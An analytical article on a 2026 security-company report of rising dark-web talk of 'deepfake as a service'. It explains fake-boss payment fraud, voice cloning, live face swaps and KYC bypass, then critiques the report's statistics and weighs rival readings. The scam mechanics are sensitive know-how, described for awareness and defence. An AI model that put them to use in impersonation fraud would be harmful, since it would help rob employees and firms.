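# The June 2026 report of a 39% rise in dark-web talk of "deepfake as a service"

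## How fake-boss scams work and where deepfakes enter

A deepfake is audio, image or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In "deepfake as a service", criminals sell or rent deepfake tools or finished deepfakes to people who could not make them alone. In June 2026 the security company NordStellar reported in *Deepfake-as-a-service discussions top all of 2025 in just 5 months* that posts about this trade on dark-web forums and the messaging app Telegram had already exceeded the total for all of 2025 by 39%. The company tied the rise to "fake boss" scams, in which a criminal poses as an executive to obtain a payment, and the trade press repeated the link. TechRadar wrote in *'Deepfake as a service' sees 39% spike in dark web conversations* (2026) that experts feared a new wave of such scams, although the only expert in the article is Vakaris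 Noreika of NordStellar.

NordStellar sells dark-web monitoring to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. It began as a product of Nord Security, the maker of NordVPN, according to Global Security Mag's *Nord Security introduces NordStellar*. Since August 2026, its sister brand NordLayer has offered it as NordLayer Intelligence. Strictly, the dark web is made up of sites that can be reached only through anonymity software such as Tor. Security companies often include Telegram channels as well, though anyone can install Telegram on a phone.

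### The scam without AI

A fake-boss scam, or CEO fraud, tricks an employee into paying money or handing over data to a criminal who poses as an executive. The FBI counts it as a form of business email compromise (BEC), its category for payment fraud through hacked or imitated business correspondence. BEC also includes false supplier invoices. The fraud is older than the deepfake. A 2016 FBI notice, *Business E-mail Compromise*, already defined BEC, and the word "deepfake" appeared only in 2017, as Palmer (2026) recounts in *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks*.

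The criminal first researches who can release a payment, whose orders that person would obey and what sort of payment would look ordinary. Company websites and professional profiles show names, titles and reporting lines. More detailed information tends to come from a hacked mailbox, where invoices show what the company owes and when. A careful criminal will time the attack for when the target is expecting a bill. According to the FBI's *Business Email Compromise*, a notice about virtual meetings, criminals have also used hacked staff accounts to sit in on video calls and learn how a business runs from day to day.

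Next the criminal needs a channel the employee will trust, either by taking over the executive's real account or by imitating it. The APWG's *Trends Report Q2 2026* (2026), from an industry group that tracks phishing, lists deceptive email addresses and domain names among the usual tricks. One swapped letter in a company's domain can be enough to fool a reader in a hurry. A hacked account works much better, because the message comes from the right address and the criminal can answer if the employee writes back to ask whether the request is real. Imitating an executive on WhatsApp is easy. Criminals in Singapore opened accounts with the executive's name and a publicly available photo, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving Impersonation Of Companies' Senior Executives* (2026).

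The scammer then makes a request, usually urgent and secret. The journalist Wayne Rash wrote that the email version targets organisations that depend on "employees' unquestioning obedience to their supervisors" (Rash, 2019). Urgency gives the employee little time to doubt the request, and secrecy keeps colleagues who might question it from hearing about it. In the Singapore cases, the criminals put victims to work on "confidential projects" and had them sign non-disclosure agreements, so that talking to a colleague would have felt like a breach of contract.

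The employee makes the payment, typically by wire transfer. The instruction looks genuine to the bank because an authorised person gave it.

From there the money moves on through other accounts, often abroad. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) reports that in 2023 the money often passed through banks in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong, and that more payments were going straight to institutions that hold accounts for payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a similar case, though the impostor posed as a property-title company rather than a boss. In March 2025 an elderly house buyer in Missouri received false instructions to wire over $1.3 million. The owner of the receiving account was the victim of a separate overpayment scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon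 lost $6 million to the same account, and got the transfer recalled only because the bank had frozen the account over the Missouri case. Thieves and investigators both need to act quickly. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion in attempted thefts that it pursued.

### What a voice or a face adds to an email

All of this works in writing, and AI can improve the writing. Chatbots quickly produce official-sounding emails in a chief executive's style, one of the uses that CU Times highlighted in *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). But the employee can still reread the email, forward it or wait before responding.

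A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice, made from a recording of it. Criminals use it to overcome an employee's doubts about the emailed order. They follow the email with a call or voice message in which the boss seems to repeat the order, which looks like independent confirmation. On a live call, the criminal can also press for an answer. An employee who tries to check by calling the number in the suspicious email reaches the criminal and hears what sounds like the boss. A voice clone doesn't defeat a call-back check, in which the employee contacts the boss through a number or channel already on file, unless the criminal controls that channel too.

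Criminals use recorded fake video at the meeting stage, preparing it in advance and playing it into a call as though the executive were present. They can redo a clip until it looks right, but a recording can't respond to questions, so the meeting has to follow a script. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) shows a related fraud, with faked officials instead of faked bosses. ASEAN TechSec's *Singapore Police detail deepfake Zoom scam impersonating senior government officials* reported that all the sound came through a single account instead of from each participant, as one would expect if somebody were playing prepared material. One faked official acknowledged the victim's attendance in the closing remarks. A supposed lawyer asked for money afterwards, so nobody needed to ask for it on screen.

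A live face swap is software that replaces the caller's face with another during a video call. It lets a scammer who appears to be the executive answer questions, interrupt, or look annoyed at being doubted. The Singapore Police Force's *Joint Advisory On Scams Involving Digital Manipulation* (2025) describes the usual sequence. A WhatsApp message invites the employee to a live Zoom call with senior executives, whose appearance the police believe the scammers had altered, and a second scammer, posing as the company's lawyer, sends a non-disclosure agreement or board letter to the victim's personal email address. The deception can last for days. In one case from the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), a finance director received the first message two days before the planned video conference, and then a call from the supposed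 lawyer.

Fake meetings did not begin with deepfakes, however. Between 2019 and 2021, the FBI saw a rise in complaints about criminals who used a hacked executive account to invite staff to a video call, showed a still picture of the boss with no sound or faked audio, claimed that the equipment was not working properly, and then gave the payment order by chat or follow-up email. A working face swap helps the criminal by removing the need for that excuse, but the gain is smaller than a comparison with plain email would suggest.

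Deepfakes can also help criminals open accounts to receive the stolen money. A bank or exchange runs an identity check, often called KYC for "know your customer", to confirm who is opening an account. Many of these checks are automatic and ask for a photo of a document and a short video of the applicant's face. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, describes AI-made faces, videos and documents that can pass them. With these, a criminal can open accounts under invented or stolen identities without imitating an executive.

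### How voice cloning and live face swapping work

A voice-cloning system uses a model that has learned from many recordings how human voices differ. The criminal supplies a sample of speech from the person to be imitated. For an executive, an interview or a results presentation is enough. The system turns the sample into a compact numerical description of the voice, including its pitch, timbre, accent and rhythm. It then generates speech in that voice, using whatever words the criminal wants.

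Criminals can feed words to a voice clone as text or as speech. Text suits a voice message, since a live conversation would stall while the operator typed. For a live call, criminals can use voice conversion, where one person speaks and the system outputs the same words, with much the same timing, in the boss's voice. A short or noisy voice sample gives a poorer likeness, and strong emotion or a language missing from the sample can expose the fake. Conversion also takes a moment, so the speaker may seem slow to reply. Ordinary phone lines carry only part of the range of a human voice, which removes detail that might reveal the clone.

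A live face swap needs a person in front of a camera and one or more pictures of the target. In each frame, the software finds that person's face, works out the head angle and expression, generates the target's face to match, and blends it into the picture. A "virtual camera" program then feeds the altered video to the meeting software as if it came from a normal webcam.

The main constraint on a live face swap is time. At 25 frames a second, the software has 40 milliseconds to process each frame, whereas someone making a recorded fake can spend hours on a clip and discard bad takes. Quick head turns, a hand across the face or uneven light can break the illusion. The swap usually changes only the face, leaving the hair, build and voice of the person at the camera. That person therefore also needs a voice clone, and any delay between the two systems puts the lips out of sync with the words.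 The Singapore police found that fault in the Zoom footage, along with a distorted background and a partly hidden Zoom logo that did not line up with the figures in front. Victims see a small, compressed picture on a work call and have no particular reason to study it as investigators do.

### Cybercrime as a service

A fraudster does not need to understand the software if someone else will run it for a fee. Cybercrime as a service is the sale or rental of criminal tools and labour, so buyers need little skill. An older example is the rented denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic from many machines until real visitors cannot get through. An attacker working alone has to gain control of those machines, often by infecting thousands of computers. A customer of a "booter" or "stresser" site pays a fee and enters the target's address, and the operator does the rest. Europol's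 *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) says that the wide availability of these services sustains the attacks, and notes how little effort each attack now takes.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, explain why criminal markets moved from selling tools to selling services. The early tools were hard to use, so a second market grew up around helping buyers set them up and operate them. Sellers later found it more profitable to package access to a tool with the labour of running it, and separate groups came to specialise in separate parts of a crime. Under this model, a fraudster who has a convincing story and a bank account to receive the money can buy the deepfaked voice or face from someone else. NordStellar uses "deepfake as a service" more broadly, to cover virtual cameras, fake documents and synthetic profiles as well as voice cloning, face swapping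 and synthetic video. Several of these are more useful for getting past an identity check than for deceiving a finance department.

On dark-web marketplaces, buyers and sellers trade from listings, much as on a legal shopping site. Europol describes forums as the place where newcomers get tutorials, groups recruit and vet members, sellers advertise stolen data, and users regroup after the police close a market. On Telegram, sellers broadcast offers to channel subscribers and settle terms in private messages. A "post" in any of these places may therefore be an advertisement, a question from a beginner, or a complaint about a seller who took the money and disappeared.

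Scammers who target individuals rather than companies also buy deepfakes. In a romance or investment scam, a fraudster builds trust with a victim over weeks before asking for money. In the cryptocurrency version, according to the FBI, the fraudster makes contact through a text message, an advertisement or a dating app and soon moves to a private chat. The victim puts money into a fake trading platform that displays fake profits, and the scammers demand taxes and fees when the victim tries to withdraw it. Organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of these operations, many from guarded compounds, and use victims of human trafficking as forced labour. The workers pose as other people, and sooner or later a victim asks for a video call. A live face swap works as well for that call as for impersonating a chief executive, and a seller advertising one may not specify the intended buyer.

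## What the report counted and what the 39% compares

NordStellar used its own monitoring platform to count posts on dark-web forums and on the Telegram channels it watches, for all of 2024, all of 2025 and January to May 2026. It did this for six kinds of crime sold "as a service": deepfakes, denial-of-service attacks (DDoS), phishing, ransomware, stealers and other malware. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and a stealer copies saved passwords and login data from an infected computer. NordLayer has republished the report under its own name, but the figures in both versions come from NordStellar's single count.

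NordStellar's method note acknowledges that the data show "discussion volume, not necessarily active services", but its next sentence calls sustained high volume "a reliable indicator of market activity". NordStellar gives no evidence for this. It could have compared the posts with a list of working services, or read a sample of them to see how many offered anything for sale, but it reports doing neither. The claim may still be true, but for now anyone who concludes from the rise in posts that criminals are buying more deepfakes is assuming it.

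### The total and the monthly rate

NordStellar's text gives the deepfake result only as a percentage. Compare the Cloud's trade-press article *Dark web deepfake-as-a-service posts up 39% in five months* (2026) gives the counts, which are 924 posts for January to May 2026 and 663 for all of 2025. The 39% is the increase from 663 to 924.

The 39% rise compares 924 posts from the first five months of 2026 with 663 posts from all of 2025. That is about 185 posts a month in 2026, compared with about 55 a month in 2025. So the monthly rate in early 2026 was about 3.3 times the 2025 average, an increase of well over 200%.

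NordStellar's report also gives the figure of 3.3, but as a forecast that posts for all of 2026 would come to about 3.3 times the 2025 total if the pace held. The numbers match because scaling five months up to twelve is the same calculation as comparing monthly averages. The comparison of averages, however, uses only posts that NordStellar had already counted, so it requires no guess about the rest of 2026.

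The usual summary, "a 39% rise", therefore makes the change in the data look much smaller than it was. It can also make the trade look bigger than it was, since a percentage doesn't show how many posts there were. NordStellar was finding 185 deepfake posts a month, or about six a day, across everything it watched. For comparison, NordLayer's *The release of Claude Opus 4.6 correlates with a record rise* (2026), which draws on the same platform, found roughly 2,500 posts a month that mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a similar mainstream AI tool.

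### How headlines blurred the comparison

NordStellar's 39% figure compares posts from January to May 2026 with "the total for all of 2025", and Compare the Cloud also gave the 663 figure for the full year. TechRadar's 24 June headline announced a "39% spike in dark web conversations" without mentioning the periods compared, so a reader could easily assume the comparison was with the same five months of 2025.

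On the correct reading, the rate more than tripled, from 55 posts a month to 185. If the 663 posts had appeared between January and May 2025, the earlier rate would have been 133 a month and the increase a factor of 1.4. Readers would reasonably take that for steady growth in an established trade.

A true year-on-year comparison needs the count for January to May 2025, which NordStellar's text does not give. Those five months cannot have had more than the 663 posts counted for the whole year, so the year-on-year rise was at least 39%. It would be exactly 39% only if every deepfake post of 2025 had appeared by the end of May. If the posts had been spread evenly over the year, 276 would have appeared in those five months, and the count for the same months of 2026 would be 3.3 times as high. If the posts had been concentrated towards the end of 2025, the rise would be larger still.

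*Service Disruptions from Deepfakes Soar* (2026), on a manufacturing trade site, was no clearer. It described posts as "surging 39 percent in the first five months of 2026", which sounds like growth between January and May, and then added that they had already passed the 2025 total. Its headline also refers to service disruptions, which NordStellar did not measure, instead of deepfakes sold as a service.

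Even Compare the Cloud, which has the comparison right, could mislead a quick reader. It says that the 39% increase outpaces cybercrime as a service in general, which had reached 74% of the 2025 total. The 39% is the rise above the 2025 total for deepfakes, so the figure to compare with 74% is 139%.

### The other categories as a control

Watching more channels would have raised NordStellar's count of deepfake posts even if criminals were posting no more than before. The other five categories offer a rough test of this, since a wider search should turn up more posts in those categories too.

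| Category | Posts in 2025 | Posts, Jan–May 2026 | Five months as share of 2025 total | Monthly rate compared with 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 663 | 924 | 139% | 3.3 times | not stated |
| DDoS | about 2,490 | 2,862 | 115% | 2.8 times | up 23% |
| Malware | about 2,550 | 1,454 | 57% | 1.4 times | up 33% |
| Phishing | not stated | not stated | 53% | 1.3 times | down 24% |
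| Ransomware | not stated | not stated | 51% | 1.2 times | down 9% |
| Stealers | not stated | not stated | 35% | 0.8 times | down 56% |
| All six | 9,234 | 6,866 | 74% | 1.8 times | not stated |

The percentages and the combined totals for all six categories come from NordStellar. The deepfake counts, 924 and 663, come from Compare the Cloud and don't appear in NordStellar's own text. The monthly rates and the 2025 figures for DDoS and malware are calculated from these numbers by division. Subtracting deepfakes, DDoS and malware from the totals leaves about 3,530 posts for the other three categories in 2025 and 1,626 for the five months of 2026. The 2026 figure is 46% of the 2025 one, which is plausible given the three categories' individual percentages of 53%, 51% and 35%. This gives some support to the deepfake counts.

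Posts in all six categories together rose from about 770 a month to about 1,370, or 1.8 times the earlier rate. Deepfakes grew faster than the rest, so their share of the total rose from 7.2% to 13.5%. If NordStellar had simply searched more sources with the same mix of posts, the share would not have changed, because every count would have grown by the same proportion. After adjusting for the general rise of 1.8 times, deepfake posts were at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, which is much less than the unadjusted 3.3 times but still a large increase.

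The 1.8 is a poor comparison because it includes the deepfake posts. The other five categories grew 1.7 times, mostly because of DDoS, and the four besides DDoS grew only 1.2 times. NordStellar wrote that deepfakes "led the increase". They had the highest growth rate, but DDoS added more posts. Monthly DDoS posts rose by about 365, which was about 60% of the whole increase, while deepfake posts rose by 130, or about 21%.

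The size of the deepfake rise relative to other categories therefore depends on which categories seem the fairest comparison, and nothing in the report settles that. Deepfake posts doubled relative to the other five categories and rose about 2.8 times relative to the four that exclude DDoS. It is reasonable to leave DDoS out, since a jump that large probably has causes of its own, but also reasonable to keep it in, because whatever NordStellar changed in its search might have added both DDoS and deepfake posts.

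NordLayer's study of AI discussions allows another comparison, with other talk about AI and crime on the same platform over the same months. Posts that mentioned both AI and phishing rose from 41 a month in 2025 (497 in total) to 61 a month in the first five months of 2026 (303 in total). Posts about chatbots built for criminals, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, rose from 13 a month (155 in total) to 19 (93 in total). Both rates rose by a factor of between 1.4 and 1.5. Posts about deepfakes increased faster than these too, so if these two topics are typical, general growth in criminal talk about AI does not explain the whole rise.

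(Oddly, NordLayer wrote that the criminal chatbots had "barely moved". Their monthly rate had gone up by 44%. The company had set a part-year count beside a full year, which made a rising rate look flat.)

### What if the new channels were different?

The control fails if NordStellar widened its search unevenly. If it added a batch of Telegram channels devoted to fake faces and identity checks, for example, the deepfake count would rise and the ransomware count would barely change. The deepfake share would then rise only because NordStellar had started looking where the deepfake sellers were.

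Few such posts would be needed. If the deepfake category had grown only as fast as the other five, NordStellar would have found about 460 posts in it between January and May. It found 924, about 464 more, or three a day.

This is a real possibility because the sources did change. The June report does not mention the change, but NordLayer's follow-up, *Cybercrime discussions are moving toward Telegram, new research finds* (2026), does. It covers the same period as the deepfake report, January 2024 to May 2026, and seven categories that include deepfakes. NordLayer monitored 86 forums and 1,890 Telegram channels over that time, but not the same ones throughout, because new sources appeared, some closed, and police shut down others. The company acknowledges that its year-on-year comparisons reflect changes in sources as well as activity. This caveat is much more useful than the one about discussion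 volume and should accompany the 39% figure.

The follow-up also reports that posts shifted from forums towards Telegram, whose share, averaged over the seven categories, rose from 28% in 2025 to 45% in early 2026. If a hypothetical category started with 72 forum posts and 28 Telegram posts a month, and only Telegram grew until its share reached 45%, Telegram would have 59 posts and the total would be 131. Roughly doubling the Telegram posts would therefore multiply the total by 1.3, which is close to what NordStellar found for malware, phishing and ransomware. For deepfakes to reach 3.3 times in the same way, Telegram's share would have to rise to about 78%. That is far above the average, but the average is unweighted, and a single category could differ widely from it.

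Vakaris Noreika, the expert whom both companies quote, attributes the shift to police seizures of forums such as LeakBase and to the ease of joining Telegram. Even if he is right and NordLayer's choice of channels played no part, the count could rise without any new sellers. On a forum, a seller can keep one advertisement going in one thread for months. In a busy Telegram channel, the same advertisement soon scrolls out of sight, so the seller has a reason to post it again.

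A straightforward solution is to repeat the count using only the sources that were open and monitored for the whole period. If deepfake posts had tripled in that fixed group, the changing pool of sources would no longer be a serious objection. NordLayer presumably has the data for this recount.

### What NordStellar left out

The report's most basic omission is that it doesn't list its search terms. For its study of AI discussions, NordLayer named the words it looked for ("ChatGPT", "GPT-4", "Claude AI", "Gemini AI" and "Copilot AI") and explained that where it paired an AI word with a crime word, the two only had to occur somewhere in the same post, so readers can judge how loose the count is. NordStellar also describes the posts it counted in the deepfake report inconsistently. They are "on deepfakes" in the summary, about "deepfake fraud" a few lines later, and about deepfake as a service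 in the headline. These descriptions cover different posts. For example, a forum user who shares a news story about a faked video of a politician has posted on deepfakes, but has not discussed fraud or offered a service.

NordStellar's definition of the trade adds to the uncertainty because it includes fake documents and synthetic profiles. People sold forged passports long before deepfakes existed. If the search terms included "fake documents" or something similar, part of the 924 may come from that older trade.

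The report also does not list its sources. The follow-up gives totals of 86 forums and 1,890 channels but does not name them. These totals are small compared with the coverage the company advertises. NordStellar's sales page, *Dark web monitoring*, offers customers coverage of "thousands" of forums, "tens of thousands" of Telegram channels and more than 40,000 sources in all. Its home page, *THREAT EXPOSURE PLATFORM THAT TURNS VISIBILITY INTO CONTROL*, gives both that figure and another of 36,000. The study may have included only sources where people hold discussions and left out the many that only dump stolen passwords. In that case, the rule for choosing sources matters, because a few channels could change the result.

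The company sells a subscription that searches these places for a customer's name, leaked passwords and other data. Prices start at $5,000 a year for up to 900 monitored assets. It also sells data-breach monitoring, a service that finds and removes imitations of a customer's brand, and a tool that looks for weak points in internet-facing systems. The report recommends dark-web monitoring among its defences, and that commercial interest is a reason to want to see the full method. It is a weak reason to think the company inflated the number, because the company opened the report with 39% when it could have opened with a tripling.

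NordStellar does not say whether it removed duplicates, so one advertisement posted fifty times may count once or fifty times. A single seller who posted the same offer every day in three channels would have produced 453 posts between January and May, nearly half the total and almost exactly the excess over the other categories. Repeated advertisements from one seller also violate the assumption of independence behind the usual statistical tests, which would otherwise easily show that a change from 55 posts a month to 185 is too large for chance. A count of distinct accounts would help, but NordStellar gives none.

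It also counts offers, questions and complaints the same, though they mean different things for the size of the trade. A rise made up mostly of offers would suggest more sellers or busier ones, but the increase could also come mostly from questions, which would suggest curiosity that sellers may not be able to satisfy.

The missing 2024 figure for deepfakes matters because the comparison assumes that 2025 was a normal year. NordStellar retrieved counts for 2024 and reports the change from 2024 to 2025 for the other five categories, but not for deepfakes. It also does not give a 2024 total for all six, from which the deepfake figure might be calculated by subtraction. The number of posts in these categories varies widely from year to year. Posts about stealers, for example, fell by 56% in 2025. If deepfake posts fell by a similar amount that year, some of the 2026 rise would be a recovery,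 but if they doubled, the rise would continue a boom that had already begun.

Monthly figures would help most, and they exist. According to Compare the Cloud, NordStellar tracked posts month by month from January 2024, and NordLayer's AI study used monthly counts to place a 44% jump in February 2026. The text of the deepfake report gives only the two totals, which fit very different monthly patterns. Deepfake posts could have stayed at 55 a month through December and then risen to 185 a month in January, as might happen if NordStellar had added a group of channels at the new year. They could have grown by about 17% every month, from 20 in January 2025 to nearly 250 in May 2026, which would look like an accelerating market. Or they could have stayed at 55 in every month of 2026 but one, when a police raid or a much-discussed new tool set off a burst of about 700 posts. In that last case the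 volume would not have been sustained, and NordStellar's reason for treating posts as a sign of a market would not apply.

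## Three readings of the rise

Even if posts about deepfake as a service did triple, and NordStellar did not simply start watching busier channels, the rise could mean different things for a company worried about fake-boss fraud. NordStellar treats it as a warning of more attacks. Research on criminal forums suggests that criminals may talk about deepfakes far more than they use them. The trade may also be growing but mostly supplying people who aren't targeting finance departments.

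### The case for expecting more fake-boss fraud

Vakaris Noreika of NordStellar argues that generative AI has made deepfakes quicker to produce and more realistic, and that this has probably driven the growth in the trade. Sellers pass those gains on to people without technical skills, who can then attack on a larger scale. An employee who might have doubted an emailed instruction now gets a convincing call from a manager, without the usual signs of a fake. Noreika does not set the argument out in steps, but it needs roughly these:

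1. Deepfakes are getting faster to make and harder to recognise.
2. Sellers offer them to criminals who could not make them alone.
3. A faked voice or face makes a fraudulent payment request more likely to succeed.
4. More posts mean more buying and selling.
5. Enough of the buyers will use what they buy against companies.

If all five hold, companies should expect more fake-boss fraud. The increase could be steep, because cheap services raise the number of attempts, more realistic fakes raise the success rate, and the two effects multiply. If attempts doubled and each was one and a half times as likely to work, thefts would triple.

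The claims about quality and access are the easiest to accept. NordStellar assumes the link between posts and sales, and it offers little support for the idea that buyers will target companies. It notes that business email compromise (BEC) cost victims more than $3 billion in 2025, which shows that the fraud is profitable. But it was profitable long before anyone could rent a face swap, so criminals who already make money from email may see little reason to buy one. Only one of the three BEC examples that NordStellar takes from the FBI involves a fake boss, a chief executive who asks an assistant to buy gift cards. The others are a false change to a supplier's bank details and a fraudulent wire instruction in a property sale.

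NordStellar is also less certain than its headings suggest. In one heading, it says deepfakes "power a new era" of fake-boss scams, but in the text under the main headline, it says only that the trend "might point to a new wave".

### What the FBI, FinCEN and Europol wrote

NordStellar cites the FBI, FinCEN (the US Treasury's financial crimes unit) and Europol in support, reporting that they describe AI-made voice and video impersonations of executives as a way to win victims' trust and pressure them into paying. This is a fair summary of everything the three have published, but it makes their statements sound more alike, and better supported by evidence, than they are.

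The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) lists ways criminals "may use" the technology. One is to generate video for live chats with "alleged company executives, law enforcement, or other authority figures". The entries on cloned voices cover relatives in distress and access to bank accounts, but not bosses. In its annual report for 2025, the FBI does connect voice cloning with requests for wire payments, and adds that not all business email compromise tactics involve AI. The FBI repeated the line about video chats almost word for word in a July 2026 notice about scammers who pose as its own staff, but the repetition adds no evidence about fake bosses.

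FinCEN (2024) based its claims about fake identity documents and impersonated executives on different kinds of evidence, a distinction that NordStellar's paraphrase leaves out. For the documents, FinCEN drew on its own analysis of the suspicious-activity reports that banks file. For executives, it wrote that criminals have "reportedly" impersonated them, and cited other agencies' publications and two news stories, from CNN and CNBC. This difference doesn't show that executive impersonation is rare, because a bank is much better placed to spot a forged passport than to learn about a faked video call inside a customer's company.

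In its 2026 assessment, Europol credits generative AI with "enhanced realism" in BEC and CEO fraud. It does not specify whether the realism comes from a face, a voice or a better-written email, and its examples of impersonation are of bank helpdesks and police. Europol's 2025 assessment was more explicit, warning that voice cloning and live video deepfakes amplify the threat from criminals who impersonate people (quoted in Fortune, 2025). TechRepublic's *Europol Warns Criminal Networks Are Embracing AI* listed deepfakes of trusted executives among that assessment's examples, and noted that many of them were already familiar.

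The three bodies therefore support the claim that criminals use AI to pose as executives. Europol also supports Noreika's general mechanism, since it expects accessible AI tools to lower the barrier to entry and let criminals operate at larger scale. But in these passages, none of the three estimates how often a fake executive appears on a call or traces the fake to a paid service. The sources are also not fully independent, because FinCEN's footnote on executives cites a guide that the FBI co-wrote, and *Criminals Increasing Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud*, from the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, refers readers to the FBI's notice.

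The CFTC also points out that criminals could change their appearance on live video with a phone app or free, open-source software. That makes the attack look more feasible, but it also makes dark-web posts a less reliable guide to it, because an attacker with free software doesn't need to visit a dark-web market.

### The case that talk outruns use

Research on criminal forums by Hughes and colleagues, from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and two Scottish universities, gives reasons to doubt that the number of posts measures the amount of trade, though it did not examine NordStellar's count.

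On one reading, cybercriminals operate like small start-ups that seldom invent anything. They adopt mature technology and keep it if it makes an existing scheme cheaper or bigger. They have no investors to fund them through failures, and the police and competitors make failure more likely, so most experiments end before they reach any scale. By this reasoning, deepfakes will catch on only if they solve a problem for people who already make money from fraud.

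Hughes and colleagues think dull work, such as administration, handling customers and getting the money out, is what holds criminals back. They think technical skill is rarely the problem, because ready-made tools are plentiful. In a fake-boss scam, the equivalent dull work would be getting into a mailbox, learning which payment is due and finding an account to receive it, and a cheap deepfake of the boss's face does none of this.

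Criminals talk so much about tools they don't use partly because they enjoy the discussion. When sellers advertised chatbots built for crime, forum members speculated at length and asked for free access, but hardly anyone described using the tools successfully. The researchers see those threads mainly as a shared pastime. They found similar interest in deepfakes for commercial fraud, but called the discussion "largely speculative". Much of the talk about faked voices and video was about stories in the security press.

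Warnings about deepfake fraud may themselves add to the count. A security company publishes a warning, journalists repeat it, forum users discuss the article, and a monitoring platform counts their discussion as posts about deepfake fraud. Without NordStellar's search terms or a sample of its posts, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 924 posts came about this way.

Hughes and colleagues also distrust the companies that publish such warnings, because these companies have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon". Those incentives are a good reason to ask for better evidence, but they do not make the warnings false. Security companies see attacks on their customers that academics reading open forums cannot.

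The Cambridge sceptics argue that if criminals had found a technique that worked, a market in tools, guides and services would have grown up around it on the forums. Their most serious difficulty is that NordStellar may have found that market. If most of the posts it counted are offers from sellers with returning customers, they are evidence of use by the sceptics' own reasoning. The Cambridge researchers also acknowledge that studying open forums doesn't show what happens in invitation-only groups, and they suspect that any deepfake fraud against companies is the work of more professional operations.

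### Trend Micro's forecast

A forecast from the security company Trend Micro falls between the alarmed and doubtful readings. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho reviewed the criminal market at the end of 2025 and called the outlook for 2026 "not apocalyptic; it's incremental". Like Noreika, they expected deepfakes to keep getting better and cheaper, and they reported that voice and video had made CEO fraud more sophisticated. But they expected criminals to refine their existing tools gradually.

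Trend Micro's reasoning about malware is close to the Cambridge argument. Its researchers doubt that many malware authors will have a chatbot write code in the middle of an attack, because older methods are more reliable. They do not ask whether older methods are also more reliable than deepfakes, and elsewhere in the report they call the spread of deepfake technology "explosive", so the tone is uneven. Still, Trend Micro sells security products and could have profited from a more frightening forecast, which is some reason to take its calm forecast seriously.

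A tripling of posts doesn't refute Ciancaglini and Sancho's forecast of "incremental" change. They were predicting what criminals would be able to do and what they would actually do, and both can change slowly while talk increases sharply. The forecast would be much harder to reconcile with a tripling of confirmed attacks.

### The case that the trade serves other frauds

A third possibility is that the sellers are busy with other customers. No single author makes this case in full, but it draws on evidence from several of the same sources and on a point about repeat business. A fake-boss scam needs a likeness of one particular executive, perhaps for an hour. A romance scammer may need a face on camera week after week, and almost any attractive stranger's will do. Someone who opens bank accounts in bulk needs a new identity for each one. A seller who wants steady income would do better with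 the romance scammer or the account opener.

Hughes and colleagues quote a forum user who fits this description. The user sold content online behind a deepfaked "model face", answered messages with a real-time voice clone, and used a live deepfake only for the few people who insisted on a video call. This is one person's boast, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is. But it does show how someone can use the same set of tools on many victims, which they could not do with a deepfake of a particular finance director.

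The evidence on identity checks is stronger. FinCEN found in banks' reports that criminals had opened accounts with identities probably made by AI, then used the accounts to receive and launder money from cheque, card, loan and unemployment fraud. It also warned banks about webcam plug-ins that play recorded video, which resemble the virtual cameras in NordStellar's definition of the trade. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe sellers on underground forums who specialise in "KYC bypass" and provide tutorials and customer support.

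This is consistent with the AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025, which were $632 million for investment fraud and $30 million for business email compromise (BEC). The comparison is rough because the investment figure also includes scams that used chatbot-written messages or fake celebrity endorsements, which don't require a rented face-swap service.

Even if the rise came from romance scams and fake account openings, companies would still have reason to worry. Romance scammers who pay for better face swaps fund software that criminals can later rent to impersonate bosses. Accounts opened with faked identities can also receive the proceeds of fake-boss fraud.

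### Where the readings are compatible

All three readings could be partly right. Most posts might be chatter, most real sales might go to romance scammers and account openers, and a few buyers might still be preparing to impersonate executives. Those few buyers' small share of sales would limit the threat they pose, but the threat could still grow. For example, if they account for a steady one sale in twenty and total sales double, sales to them double too.

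The three readings differ on what a company can infer from the 39% rise. NordStellar's reading holds only if the rise in posts reflects a rise in trade, and if enough of that trade reaches people who attack companies. The Cambridge argument is a reason to doubt that more posts mean more trade. The evidence about romance scams and identity checks is a reason to doubt that more trade means more attacks on companies, but not that the market is growing.

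### The questions that divide them

Five questions separate the readings, and each gives a different set of expectations.

| Question | If NordStellar's warning is right | If talk outruns use | If the trade mostly serves other frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do posts track use? | Yes: most are offers or requests from buyers, and attacks rise with them | Weakly: many are news, speculation and beginners' questions | Partly: they track sales, but reveal little about fake bosses |
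| Who buys? | Criminals who target companies, including newcomers without technical skill | Few people, many of them experimenting | Romance and investment scammers, and people who open false accounts |
| Do recorded attacks involve bought services? | Increasingly, in fake-boss cases | Rarely | Often in scam compounds and account fraud, seldom in fake-boss cases |
| Are losses moving? | Fake-boss losses rise, and deepfakes account for more of them | No change that follows the posts | Losses rise in romance, investment and account fraud first |
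| Do ordinary checks stop a faked boss? | Too often they fail, because staff under pressure skip them | Usually, which gives criminals less reason to pay for a deepfake | Usually, so sellers' customers prefer victims who have no such checks |

Some of these answers will be hard to get. An employee fooled on a video call seldom knows what software the criminal used or whether the criminal rented it. Evidence of a rental is more likely to come from a seized computer or a seller's records. A shortage of confirmed cases therefore fits the sceptical reading, but it would also occur if investigators could not trace the software.

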